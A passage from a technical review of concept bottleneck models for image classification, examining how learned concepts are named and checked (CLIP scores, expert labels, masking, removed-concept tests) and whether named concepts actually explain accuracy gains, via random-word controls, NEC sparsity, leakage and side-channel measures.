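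A vision-language model, usually the small Qwen3-VL-2B, writes five captions per image from a prompt that lists attributes to describe, such as colour, shape and texture. A filter replaces class names and broader category names with a neutral term such as "the object". The language model RoBERTa learns to predict the class from a caption, and CaBM averages RoBERTa's class scores over the five captions.

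To find the concepts, Cagliyan and colleagues take correctly classified training images and use the classifier's gradients to pick out phrases that may matter. They then delete each phrase and measure the effect:

importance = max(0, class score with the phrase − class score without it)

Finally, they group phrases with similar meanings within each class, name each group after its most central phrase, and rank the groups by total importance.

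The table compares CaBM's accuracy, in per cent, with that of LaBo and HybridCBM. HybridCBM uses a stronger image encoder here than in the comparison with Res-CBM.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Food | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 87.5 | 68.1 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 96.6 | 72.1 |
| HybridCBM | 97.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 | 92.6 | 99.2 | 83.7 |
| CaBM | 96.4 | 81.1 | 76.9 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 73.9 |

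The table shows that text alone can carry most of the information for these tasks. The exception is flowers, where CaBM scored 12 points below LaBo, perhaps because the captions left out small differences between species. The table does not isolate the effect of captions, because the models use different image encoders. An earlier design, *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024), also generates text before it predicts a class. It reached 81.0% on the birds, but Cagliyan and colleagues point out that its classifier receives image features as well as the text.

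CaBM's concepts for the birds mostly describe distinctive markings and the colour and shape of body parts. GPT-3.5 classified 92% of them as associated with the right species, compared with 86% for the language-model list in VLG-CBM. When Cagliyan and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with CaBM's, using about five concepts per class, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points on the birds and the two CIFAR datasets. Concepts from the images were therefore at least as useful as the one-off list, but any advantage was small.

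They also tested whether the concepts influence predictions by adding the top concept of the correct class to each caption for the 20 classes with the most errors. Accuracy on the birds rose from 41.7% to 55.5%, with similar gains on flowers and CIFAR-100. This confirms that the classifier responds to the phrases. However, they used the correct label to choose each phrase and did not check that the phrase was true of the image.

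The captions may also be inaccurate. If the captioning model recognises a rose, it may mention thorns because roses usually have them, even if the photograph shows none. The filter would then remove the word "rose" but leave the mention of thorns. CaBM also has no layer of concept scores with fixed weights. It classifies captions with RoBERTa, which can combine their words in complicated ways, so the ranked concepts summarise the classifier's behaviour but don't fully specify how it reaches a prediction.

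### Missing words and unsupported words

A fixed list can lack the right word or phrase, such as "thorns" or "insect on a flower" in the earlier examples. A language model can write the missing phrase, but it can also write one that only sounds right, as the TBM did with "menu misrepresentation".

Testing candidate words on held-out data is a good way to filter out those that do not predict the label. *SCALE* (2026), which deals with a simulated agent, not images, likewise uses a language model to propose a concept from past errors and separate validation data to determine whether to accept it. Such tests are less effective at filtering out words that predict the label for the wrong reason. The desert plants in the squirreltail list would pass a test on any held-out photographs taken in the same places, because the background would be just as informative there.

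Open-ended search can also miss a concept. BC-LLM's proposals depend on the keyphrases, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may describe an input incompletely. If no keyphrase refers to thorns or spines, the keyphrase model cannot show that they matter, and the language model would have to propose them without that evidence. CaBM can only find phrases that occur in its captions, which depend on the attributes listed in the prompt.

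BC-LLM must also choose exactly K concepts, however many the task needs. In the simulation with clinical notes, K was six, but only five concepts affected the outcome. Every list therefore had at least one unneeded concept, and a user who didn't know the five true concepts could not be sure which one it was.

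## Tests of whether the chosen name is correct

A name that scores well may still be wrong. The name "thorns" is correct only if CLIP's score for "thorns" is high when thorns are visible and low when they are not, and the learned direction responds to the same images as that score.

Fairly good agreement on both counts may still not be enough. Let a be the correlation between CLIP's score and the actual presence of thorns, and let b be the correlation between the direction's score and CLIP's score. The correlation between the direction and the thorns then lies between

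ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, this range runs from 0 to 0.96, so the direction could follow the thorns almost perfectly or be unrelated to them. Someone has to label thorns in the images to find out.

### Agreement with expert labels

In 2025, Debole and colleagues compared automatic concept labels with expert ones on three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-drawn rooms, each with one object, and the task is to say whether the object is a red pill. Its 42 concepts cover the object's size and shape and the colours of the object, wall and floor. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 labelled concepts, such as "eyeglasses", and the task is to predict the person's labelled gender. The third is the bird dataset, which has 112 attributes.

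All the concept names came from the experts, so the lists contained no invalid entries. Three models labelled the training images: CLIP, the text-guided object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA, a vision-language model that answered yes-or-no questions. The table shows average precision (the share of assigned labels that were right) and recall (the share of correct labels that the model found).

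| Labelling model | Shapes3d, precision | Shapes3d, recall | CelebA, precision | CelebA, recall | Birds, precision | Birds, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

No model was reliable on all three datasets. On Shapes3d, picking a size, a shape and three colours at random would score about 0.12, so LLaVA did hardly better than chance. Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the images made the models less accurate, since their training data must have included ordinary colours and shapes.

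They then trained several CBMs on each dataset and measured how well each predicted the classes and the concepts. They scored the class predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall, and the concept predictions by comparing them with the expert labels.

| Model | Shapes3d, class | Shapes3d, concepts | CelebA, class | CelebA, concepts | Birds, class | Birds, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
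| CBM trained on expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Class accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the concepts. On the birds, Label-free CBM predicted species about as well as the model trained on expert labels, though its concepts were far worse. VLG-CBM had much better concepts than Label-free CBM but was worse at predicting species. On CelebA, all four models predicted the class almost perfectly, whatever the quality of their concepts.

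The concept scores are hard to interpret on their own. Debole and colleagues describe them as AUROC scores, which would make the many automatic models that score below 0.5 worse than guessing. The follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), gives 0.72 for LaBo on Shapes3d, where the earlier paper gives 0.31. It is unclear why they differ, so figures from the two papers should not be mixed. But both papers show a large gap between expert and automatic concepts. In the later one, Label-free CBM scored 0.45 on the bird concepts, slightly worse than guessing, while its class F1 was 0.67.

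In the 2025 paper, Debole and colleagues also test for leakage. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They train one classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, then repeat this with longer and longer lists. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, the difference counts as leakage. The final measure averages this advantage and runs from 0 to 1.

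On Shapes3d, leakage was 0.81 for LaBo, 0.64 for Label-free CBM and 0.18 for the model trained on expert labels. On CelebA, it reached 0.99 for a CBM trained on LLaVA's answers, possibly because the question to LLaVA began by stating the image's class, so LLaVA could answer from what is typical of that class. On the bird images, leakage was close to zero for LaBo and Label-free CBM. This is only weak evidence that their concepts were clean, because the true attributes identify the species so well that the concept scores could do little better.

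### Replacing scores with the truth

If a score measures the concept it is named after, correcting a wrong value should usually improve the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* reports this test on drawings of two types of robot. The researchers wrote the rule that links body parts to types, so they know the true value of every concept. The table shows a CBM's accuracy before and after they corrected all the concepts the model was uncertain about. In the last three rows, the model is Label-free CBM.

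| Source of the concepts and labels | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule, correct labels | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| Concepts that a person would list from the training images, correct labels | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 |

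Correct values helped the models trained on correct labels and harmed the others. With CLIP's labels, accuracy fell almost to 50%. The last row is closest to the methods in earlier sections, since its names are also words chosen by their CLIP scores.

These drops could have causes other than wrong names. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers rounded each of the model's own scores to yes or no. The classifier had evidently been using small differences in the scores, such as 0.3 against 0.4 for a part absent from both images. A user who reads both scores as "absent" misses the information that decides the prediction.

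The robots also show why average agreement with experts can be misleading. A language model and a simulated expert both gave the right value for about 80% of concepts. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

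### The offset between image and text vectors

One reason a high similarity can mislead is the offset between CLIP's image and text vectors, mentioned earlier. Let m be the average image vector, and write an image's vector as f = m + d, where d is what distinguishes that image from the average. The score for a word with text vector t is then

t·f = t·m + t·d

The term t·m is the same for every image but differs between words. Suppose it is 0.19 for "thorns" and 0.23 for "garden". A photograph with clear thorns and no garden might have t·d = 0.03 for "thorns" and −0.01 for "garden". Both words then score 0.22, although only "thorns" fits the photograph.

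It is therefore safe to compare images on a single word, but not words on a single image. Using one threshold for all words has the same problem, which may be why Label-free CBM's filter deleted the concept "legs" for a dataset with many horses and deer. Subtracting the average image vector, as SpLiCE does, removes the term t·m.

Nearest-vector naming has a related problem. All text vectors share a common part, which gives even unrelated words a cosine similarity of roughly 0.67. A vector pointing exactly along this common part would have a similarity of √0.67, or about 0.82, to every word on the list, but carry no information about any of them. Res-CBM's new vectors start close to the common part, so a similarity of 0.8 between a finished vector and its name could be left over from the starting point. Subtracting the average text vector from both before comparing them would show how much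 of the match is specific to the word.

### Which object a word describes

CLIP summarises a whole image in one vector, which may record that something is red without recording which object is. In the extreme case where the encoder added up a vector for each feature, a red pill in front of a blue wall would have the same vector as a blue pill in front of a red wall, and no text could match one image better than the other. Researchers use the term "attribute binding" for the ability to connect an attribute to the right object.

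Shapes3d tests this ability, although Debole and colleagues did not design their experiment to do so. Thirty of its 42 concepts apply the same ten colours to the floor, the wall and the object. CLIP may recognise every colour in the scene and still assign them to the wrong surfaces. This would explain its low scores just as well as the artificial style of the images does. It would help tell the two explanations apart to count how often CLIP's wrong answer for the object's colour was the colour of the wall or floor.

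The bird attributes also require binding colours to parts, since 16 of the 112 describe some part of the bird as black, from the crown to the under-tail. Grounding DINO, which locates phrases in the image, labelled the birds much more accurately than CLIP. But it had low precision on Shapes3d, so locating phrases does not fully solve the problem.

These comparisons use the original CLIP models, so they do not show how well newer image-text encoders bind attributes. A better encoder would also be of limited use with Res-CBM's candidates, because they are single words and cannot express "black throat".

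### Right concept, wrong part of the image

A model can also predict a concept correctly by detecting something that usually appears with it. Sinha and Zhang describe two early signs of this in CBMs. One study found that the image areas that most influenced a concept's prediction included irrelevant background. Another found that models still predicted certain concepts after the researchers masked the parts of the image that showed those concepts.

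Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, measured the problem across twelve models. For each concept present in a test image, they found the location that raised its score the most, centred a 90 × 90 pixel square on it, and counted a hit if the square touched the region that annotators had marked for the concept. The table shows the percentage of hits for three earlier models and their own EA-CBM. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score.

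| Model | Objects | Animals and vehicles | Buildings | Artificial birds | Birds (CUB) | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 55.5 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 34.3 | 91.3 |
| Learning-to-search | 56.0 | 58.6 | 51.3 | 72.8 | 32.0 | 83.2 |
| CEM | 52.7 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 77.5 | 47.2 | 86.8 |
| EA-CBM | 83.2 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 99.9 |

On the CUB birds, both label-free methods missed the right region about two-thirds of the time. The test is lenient, because the square covers about a sixth of an image at CLIP's usual input size. The square's size also helps explain the high scores on faces, which fill much of the picture.

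Concept accuracy is a poor guide to the evidence behind a prediction. On household objects, CEM predicted concepts nearly as well as EA-CBM, with an average precision of 86.8% against 88.4%, but its hit rate was 30 points lower. In one example, CEM correctly reported a cat's leg, but its strongest evidence for the leg was in the background.

EA-CBM avoids most of these errors by learning from marked regions. It scores each concept at every location and averages those scores to get the concept score. Training rewards high scores inside the marked region and penalises them outside it. It also rewards the model when blurring the marked region lowers the concept score more than blurring another part of the same object. With concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images, EA-CBM still had more hits than any earlier model on all six datasets.

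The most informative result came from switching off the training on regions, which reduced hits on the CUB birds from 98.4% to 17.8%. The average precision of the concepts rose slightly, from 32.0% to 32.8%, and class accuracy barely changed. The two models would therefore look about equally good in a test that compares scores only with image-level labels.

Removing part of the image is a more direct check than a map of influential locations, because a vector at one location can contain information from elsewhere in the image. When Yan and colleagues removed the named region from test images, EA-CBM's concept scores fell by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. Removing other regions lowered them by at most 0.21. The effect was specific to the named region, though small on some datasets.

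The same check would work for residual directions. If painting out a rose's thorns doesn't lower the image's score on a direction named "thorns", the name is wrong. Passing the check isn't enough to confirm a name, because the direction may depend on a different property of the same region, such as a beak's colour when the name refers to its length.

### Words for things that a photograph cannot show

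No region of a photograph shows a "melodious song", so neither image labels nor masking can test such a name, and the practical choice is to reject it. Gong and colleagues prompt a language model to give high scores only to candidate concepts that are visible, help to separate the classes and do not describe a shortcut such as the background.

Screening removes bad words but does not change what the model has learned. Suppose a direction responds to the branches behind a songbird. If the screening deletes both "melodious song" and "tree", the next candidate might be "slender feet", which would pass the screening but describe the direction less accurately than "tree". Screening is safer when the model discards the learned direction and uses the scores of the accepted words instead.

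### What a few hundred human labels add

Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, but checking names may need far fewer labels. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues combine image vectors from an existing encoder with expert labels for a small number of images. Their model, VH-CBM, uses a Gaussian process for each concept, a statistical method that predicts an image's label from labelled images with similar vectors. The similarity between vectors z and z′ is proportional to

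exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

where ρ is a distance learned from the data. This factor is 0.61 when the images are a distance ρ apart and 0.01 at three times that distance, so an expert's label mainly affects similar images. VH-CBM also estimates its own uncertainty and asks the expert to label the concepts it is least sure about.

The table compares concept predictions when experts had labelled 340 training images. The values are F1 scores averaged over the concepts. The second column shows the best of LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, which use no expert labels.

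| Dataset | Best automatic model | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM, 340 images | Ordinary CBM, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The 340 images are 0.71% of the training set for Shapes3d and 7% for the birds. On Shapes3d, the labels raised the concept score from 0.57 to 0.91, even though VH-CBM and LaBo both use CLIP's image vectors in this table. The image vectors must therefore contain much more information about these concepts than their similarity to a text vector shows. At least part of the error comes from matching words to images rather than from the image encoder. However, a Gaussian process can combine a vector's entries in complicated ways, so the result does not show that a single direction could represent each concept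 equally well.

Debole and colleagues also tried DINOv3, a newer encoder trained only on images. It raised the concept score on the birds from 0.82 to 0.89 but lowered it slightly on the other three datasets. Expert labels also made the probabilities more reliable. VH-CBM's calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was between 0.02 and 0.04, while LaBo's was between 0.77 and 0.89.

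VH-CBM's approach could test a name that a residual method proposes, though it cannot discover a missing concept because experts must have a list of names before they start. If Res-CBM returns "rough", one person could mark 340 images as rough or not, then compare the marks with both the learned vector's scores and CLIP's scores for the word. This would take 340 judgments, whereas labelling all 112 bird attributes in 340 images would take about 38,000.

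### Removing a known concept

Such labels show whether a proposed name fits, but not whether the method has found what the bank lacked. The direct test is to create a gap whose correct name is known:

1. Take a dataset with labelled concepts and choose one that the classes depend on. Remove it and its synonyms from the concept bank, and check that accuracy falls.
2. Keep the word in the candidate bank and run the naming method.
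3. Record whether the removed word, or a synonym, is among the names that the method returns.
4. On new images, compare the scores of the learned direction with the labels of the removed concept.
5. Repeat this with other concepts and different random starting values. Also run the method with nothing removed, to see how often the word appears anyway.

Steps 3 and 4 can disagree, and each combination points to a different fault.

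| | Direction matches the labels | Direction does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Removed word returns** | The name is correct | The right word has the wrong direction behind it |
| **Another word returns** | The method learned the feature but misnamed it | The method learned something else |

A further run should remove the word from the candidate bank as well, to see whether the method reports that no name fits.

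Removing "black wing" from the bird attributes leaves "black back", "black upperparts" and 13 other black parts, so the remaining concepts may supply the missing information. The correct answer is clearer in Shapes3d and the robot drawings, because their features can vary independently.

The experiments reported for Res-CBM, OpenCBM and CONDA do not include this test. Shang and colleagues came close. Their before-and-after comparison used datasets with labelled attributes, but they did not compare those labels with the discovered vectors. Tan and colleagues searched for concepts missing from Label-free CBM's list, but nobody knows which concepts that list is missing.

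Choi and colleagues did not use labels to check the directions they named "feathers", "wings" and "beak". Their definition of a complete bank does not require this check. They call a bank complete if some classifier can use its scores to make the same predictions on the original and the shifted images, and unnamed or misnamed directions can meet that condition equally well.

The closest published test is the simulation with clinical notes by Feng and colleagues, described earlier. Recall was the probability that one of BC-LLM's sampled lists contains a true concept, averaged over the five true concepts. If alcohol use appears in 18 of 20 lists, it counts as 0.9. Precision was the average probability that a concept on a list is one of the true five. BC-LLM's lists matched the true concepts more closely as the number of notes grew from 100 to 800. But BC-LLM had to find all five concepts at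 once, whereas a residual method has to find the one missing from an otherwise good list. The test also used text and a language model's answers, so it does not validate names chosen by CLIP.

The robot drawings in *Measuring What Matters* could be used to test a naming method, because one version of the concept bank lacks a known concept. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but this version lists only the six specific foot shapes that appear in training. In the test set, 40% of the robots have other foot shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. A working naming method would return "pointy feet" or something close to it, but the paper does not test one.

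The missing information was still inside CEM. A classifier trained on its internal vectors for robots with new foot shapes could tell pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy, but a classifier trained on the familiar shapes reached between 30% and 90% on the new ones. Information about a missing concept can therefore be present without lying along one direction that works for every image. A name chosen by a residual method may fit the training images but fail on new kinds of feet, so the removed-concept test should include some.

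### Human judgments and the case for approximate names

People can judge a name without a full set of labels, but few have been asked to judge names found through residuals. The human studies of Label-free CBM, LaBo and learning-to-search, described earlier, tested concepts from lists that a language model had written. The evaluations of Res-CBM and OpenCBM included no human study. The four clinicians who assessed BC-LLM rated how relevant its concepts were to readmission, but did not check whether the language model had read them correctly from the notes.

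A useful study would show people images from the whole range of a direction's scores and ask them to choose among the method's first choice of name, its second choice and an unrelated word, without telling them which is which. If people did not prefer the first choice to the second, there would be little reason to rely on the exact word.

An approximate name may still be good enough for debugging. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) presents a procedure in which users delete unwanted concepts and the model is then retrained to match. The paper acknowledges that bottlenecks built without concept labels also learn shortcuts, but argues that these bottlenecks make the shortcuts easier to see and remove. If OpenCBM returns "tree" for a songbird, a user can test the classifier on photographs without trees. This test is worth running even if the direction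 actually responds to leaves or green backgrounds.

This argument works best when the name looks suspicious. If a direction responds to water but is named "beak", a user who wants the model to ignore the background has no reason to delete it. Correcting the value of "beak" in one image would not help either, because the model would still use the water in the next. Plausible wrong names are therefore the most harmful for debugging, and readers are also the least likely to question them.

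## Tests of whether named concepts explain the accuracy gain

Even a correct name may have little to do with why a model became more accurate. Each concept added to a bank gives the classifier another direction along which to separate images, and that direction can raise accuracy whatever the name means. To credit the names with a gain, researchers have to compare it with the gain from meaningless names.

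### Why any words will do if there are enough of them

A CBM computes y = A·W·f + b, where the rows of W are the bank's text vectors, and a linear probe computes y = B·f + b. If the bank contains as many independent text vectors as the image vector f has entries, there is a matrix W⁺ such that W⁺·W·f = f for every image. Setting A = B·W⁺ then makes the CBM's predictions identical to the probe's, so choosing different words for such a bank changes the numbers in A but not the predictions.

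In this example, image vectors have two entries, f₁ and f₂. A probe separates roses from tulips with the score 2f₁ − 4f₂, which is positive for roses and negative for tulips. The bank contains two arbitrary words, "kettle" = (1, 0) and "tariff" = (0.6, 0.8). Weights of 5 and −5 on these words reproduce the probe, since 5·(1, 0) − 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (2, −4).

| Image | Image vector | "Kettle" score | "Tariff" score | 5 × kettle − 5 × tariff | Probe |
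|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tulip | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.76 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The model classifies both flowers correctly, but its explanation is that a rose resembles a kettle more than a tariff. The classification would also be correct with any other two words whose vectors do not lie on the same line.

The choice of words does affect how large the weights must be. If "tariff" were (0.96, 0.28), much closer to "kettle", the weights would have to be about 15.7 and −14.3. A penalty on the weights discourages such large, opposing values, which may be why the PCBM with 1,175 concepts scored far below the probe.

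Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, extended the argument to smaller banks. They considered k concept vectors filled with random numbers and asked how well the resulting scores could approximate a class score w·f + b. If f has d entries and k is smaller than d, the average squared error of the best approximation is at most

λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

where λ is the variance of the image vectors in the direction in which they vary most. At k = d the error is zero. With 1,024 entries, 512 random vectors cut this upper limit in half. The actual error can be much lower, because images vary far less in most directions than in the one that sets λ.

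The argument is therefore stronger for some models than for others. With CLIP-RN50 on CIFAR-100, LaBo's 2,000 concepts are enough to reproduce any linear classifier. Label-free CBM's 892 concepts can span at most 87% of the embedding space, and Res-CBM's 387 at most 38%, so spanning alone cannot explain Res-CBM's accuracy.

### Random text in place of descriptions

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran an early control with meaningless text in *Waffling around for Performance*. They started from a method that adds GPT-3's descriptions to class names. To recognise a waffle, the method averages CLIP's similarities between the image and texts such as "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". Some descriptions, such as "webbed feet" for Peking duck in a set of food photographs, could not have helped through their meaning. Their own version, WaffleCLIP, replaces the descriptions with random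 words ("foot loud") or random characters.

Averaged over eight datasets, CLIP's accuracy was 57.34% with class names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with random text. With a larger CLIP model, GPT-3's descriptions led by only 0.2 points. When Roth and colleagues used the best-matching description for each class instead of the average, accuracy fell. They conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging over varied wordings, which gives a more robust text vector for the class.

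The meaning of the added text still helped when it resolved an ambiguity. Adding the broad category "land use" to the class names raised accuracy on satellite images from 40.8% to 48.9%. GPT-3's descriptions also raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average when combined with random text and broad categories.

These results show a separate way that extra text can raise accuracy regardless of its meaning. The spanning argument does not explain them, because WaffleCLIP trains no classifier and every text still contains the class name.

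### Counting the concepts behind each class

To make accuracy more informative, Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts the classifier may use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero entries in A) / (number of classes)

A classifier for 200 bird species with 1,000 nonzero weights has an NEC of 5. Each class's score then depends on about five concepts, so the classifier cannot reproduce arbitrary probe weights, however large the bank is. To reach a target NEC, the researchers gradually relax the sparsity penalty until the classifier has roughly the right number of nonzero weights, then delete the smallest weights.

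The table shows accuracy in per cent with CLIP-RN50, first at an NEC of 5 and then averaged over six NEC levels from 5 to 30. The random layer has 1,024 untrained vectors for CIFAR-100, 512 for the birds and 4,096 for ImageNet.

| Concept layer | CIFAR-100, NEC 5 | CIFAR-100, average | Birds, NEC 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5 | 47.2 | 25.4 | 40.1 | 18.0 | 39.6 |
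| Label-free CBM | 56.5 | 62.2 | 31.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 62.2 |
| LaBo | 44.8 | 55.2 | 42.0 | 59.3 | 24.3 | 45.5 |
| Learning-to-search | 14.6 | 36.7 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 3.8 | 26.7 |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7 | 66.5 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 59.7 | 62.7 |

The random layer loses much of its accuracy at an NEC of 5, while VLG-CBM loses very little. Label-free CBM beats the random layer by only six points on the bird images at this NEC, so most of its accuracy there does not require meaningful concepts.

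The low scores for learning-to-search are partly due to the measure. The learning-to-search classifier connects every concept to every class, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five attributes for all 200 species, while the other models can choose a different five for each species. Learning-to-search is designed to keep the overall list of concepts short, which NEC does not reward.

A low NEC also does not rule out meaningless concepts when the image encoder suits the task very well. With a ResNet18 in place of CLIP, the random layer reached 68.9% on the birds at an NEC of 5, compared with 53.5% for Label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. If an encoder already groups images by species, almost any direction separates some species from the rest, and the classifier can pick the five most useful of the 512 directions for each species. Every such comparison therefore needs the random layer as a baseline,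 even at a low NEC.

VLG-CBM's advantage may not come entirely from better concepts. When it labels a training image, its object detector looks only for the concepts listed for that image's class. If "thorns" is listed for roses but not for cacti, no cactus image gets the label, and the model learns a "thorns" score that responds to roses in particular. That score can then help the classifier more than knowing whether thorns are present would.

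NEC also matters for reading explanations, because many tools show only the five concepts that contribute most to a decision. On the birds, Srivastava and colleagues kept the five largest weights for each species and deleted the rest. This changed 49.2% of predictions for Label-free CBM, 81.4% for LaBo and 98.3% for learning-to-search, so a list of five concepts often omits what decided these models' predictions. The same deletion changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, as expected for a model trained with about five weights per class.

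### Making accuracy depend on the list

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call spanning the "linearity problem". They trained linear CBMs on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with two absurd concept lists, one of random strings and one of terms from an article on Roman law. Both models were more than 85% accurate.

They propose two remedies. One is to test a concept list before training, by measuring how selectively its concepts respond to images. For each image, the method takes the 100 highest concept scores, turns them into shares p that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

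H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of log 100 (about 4.61) when all 100 respond equally. The table shows the average entropy for three datasets. The relevant lists for ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scenes, come from GPT-3, and the one for the birds comes from human annotators.

| Concept list | ImageNet subset | Birds | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
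| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law terms | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

An entropy of 3.66 corresponds to about 39 equally strong concepts, and 4.50 to about 90. The difference is much smaller on the birds, where the annotators' attributes give about 74 and Roman law gives 89. Entropy can therefore identify an absurd list, but it may not distinguish a good list of bird attributes from a mediocre one. It also cannot detect a missing concept, because it measures only the concepts on the list.

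The other remedy is to make the layer that predicts concept scores from the image vector nonlinear. The layer then consists of two linear maps with a function between them that sets negative values to zero, so it no longer merges with the classifier into a single linear map. Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on the ImageNet subset by about 25 points with this change, but had almost no effect without it.

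This makes accuracy a better test of the list, but it does not fully remove the spanning problem. The nonlinear layer learns to reproduce scores from a separate image-text model, and those scores are linear in that model's image vectors. If the layer reproduced them perfectly, enough random strings would again preserve all the information in those vectors. The 25-point drop must therefore depend on the layer's errors in reproducing the scores for random strings.

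Tapli and colleagues also raised accuracy without adding any concepts. They trained the classifier to match both the labels and a linear probe's predictions, which increased accuracy on the ImageNet subset from 82.3% to 85.5%. The probe itself reached 91.3%. Changing the image-text model that supplied the scores, while keeping the same image encoder, raised accuracy more, from 85.6% to 90.1%. These gains are larger than Res-CBM's lead over other named models, so a comparison of concept lists has to use the same training method and scoring model for each list. The researchers caution that models trained to match a probe still need testing for leakage.

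### Leakage and ways to limit it

A concept score leaks when it contains information about the class, or about other concepts, that the concept's true value does not contain. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately, calling the first concepts-task leakage and the second interconcept leakage.

Suppose half of the thorny plants in a dataset are roses and half are cacti. Knowing that one of these plants has thorns does not show which kind it is. But if a model scores "thorns" at 0.9 for every rose and 0.7 for every cactus, the score identifies the class.

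Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes this leak, because both plants then score 1. Researchers call the rounded values hard concepts. Rounding also discards legitimate differences in degree, and a long list of hard concepts can still leak. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so even meaningless questions could in principle separate 100 classes. Sparsity limits how many scores each class can combine, but a sparse classifier can still use a single leaking score, so rounding and sparsity work best together.

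Adding only a few names also helps. By the formula above, 15 random vectors in a space of 1,024 dimensions lower the limit on the error by only 1.5% of its full value, so arbitrary words should achieve little. But residual methods search long lists for the words that fit best, and this search could find useful directions even among meaningless strings. Testing on held-out data, as BC-LLM does with its proposals, would not reveal this, because a nonsense string that separates the classes can also do so on new images.

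A fair control would therefore run the same search on an equally long list of nonsense strings and add the same number of selected strings. The table illustrates this comparison with invented figures.

| Concept bank | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original bank | 54 |
| With 15 learned vectors | 68 |
| With the text vectors of their 15 names | 61 |
| With 15 nonsense strings found by the same search | 58 |

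In this example, the learned vectors add 14 points of accuracy. Replacing them with words leaves a gain of seven points, and replacing them with nonsense leaves four, so only three of the 14 points depend on the meaning of the words. The published results for Res-CBM do not include the nonsense control.

### How often the unnamed part decides

Many models keep an unnamed residual, like the layer R in a PCBM-h. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call any such route around the concepts a side channel and measure how often it changes the prediction. They run the model once as usual and once with the side channel fixed at a value that does not depend on the image, such as its average over the training images. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is

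SIS = (images with the same prediction in both runs) / (all images)

An SIS of 1 means that the side channel never changes the answer. In the PCBM-h for CIFAR-100, the side channel is the unnamed layer, which added 13 points of accuracy. If holding that layer's output constant lowered accuracy to the PCBM's level, SIS could be at most 0.87.

The score is easy to estimate from a test set. With 1,000 images, the measured value is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one with at least 95% probability. (Debot and Marra give a margin of two points for this case, but the inequality they use gives 4.3.)

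Unlike completeness, which measures the information in the concepts, SIS measures what the model uses. A classifier can put all its weight on the side channel even when the concept bank contains all the information needed for the task. Completeness would then be 1, although the concepts do not explain the predictions.

Debot and Marra tested several models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and MNIST-Addition, where the task is to add two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values, even on the addition task, where the concepts identify both digits and so contain everything needed for the answer.

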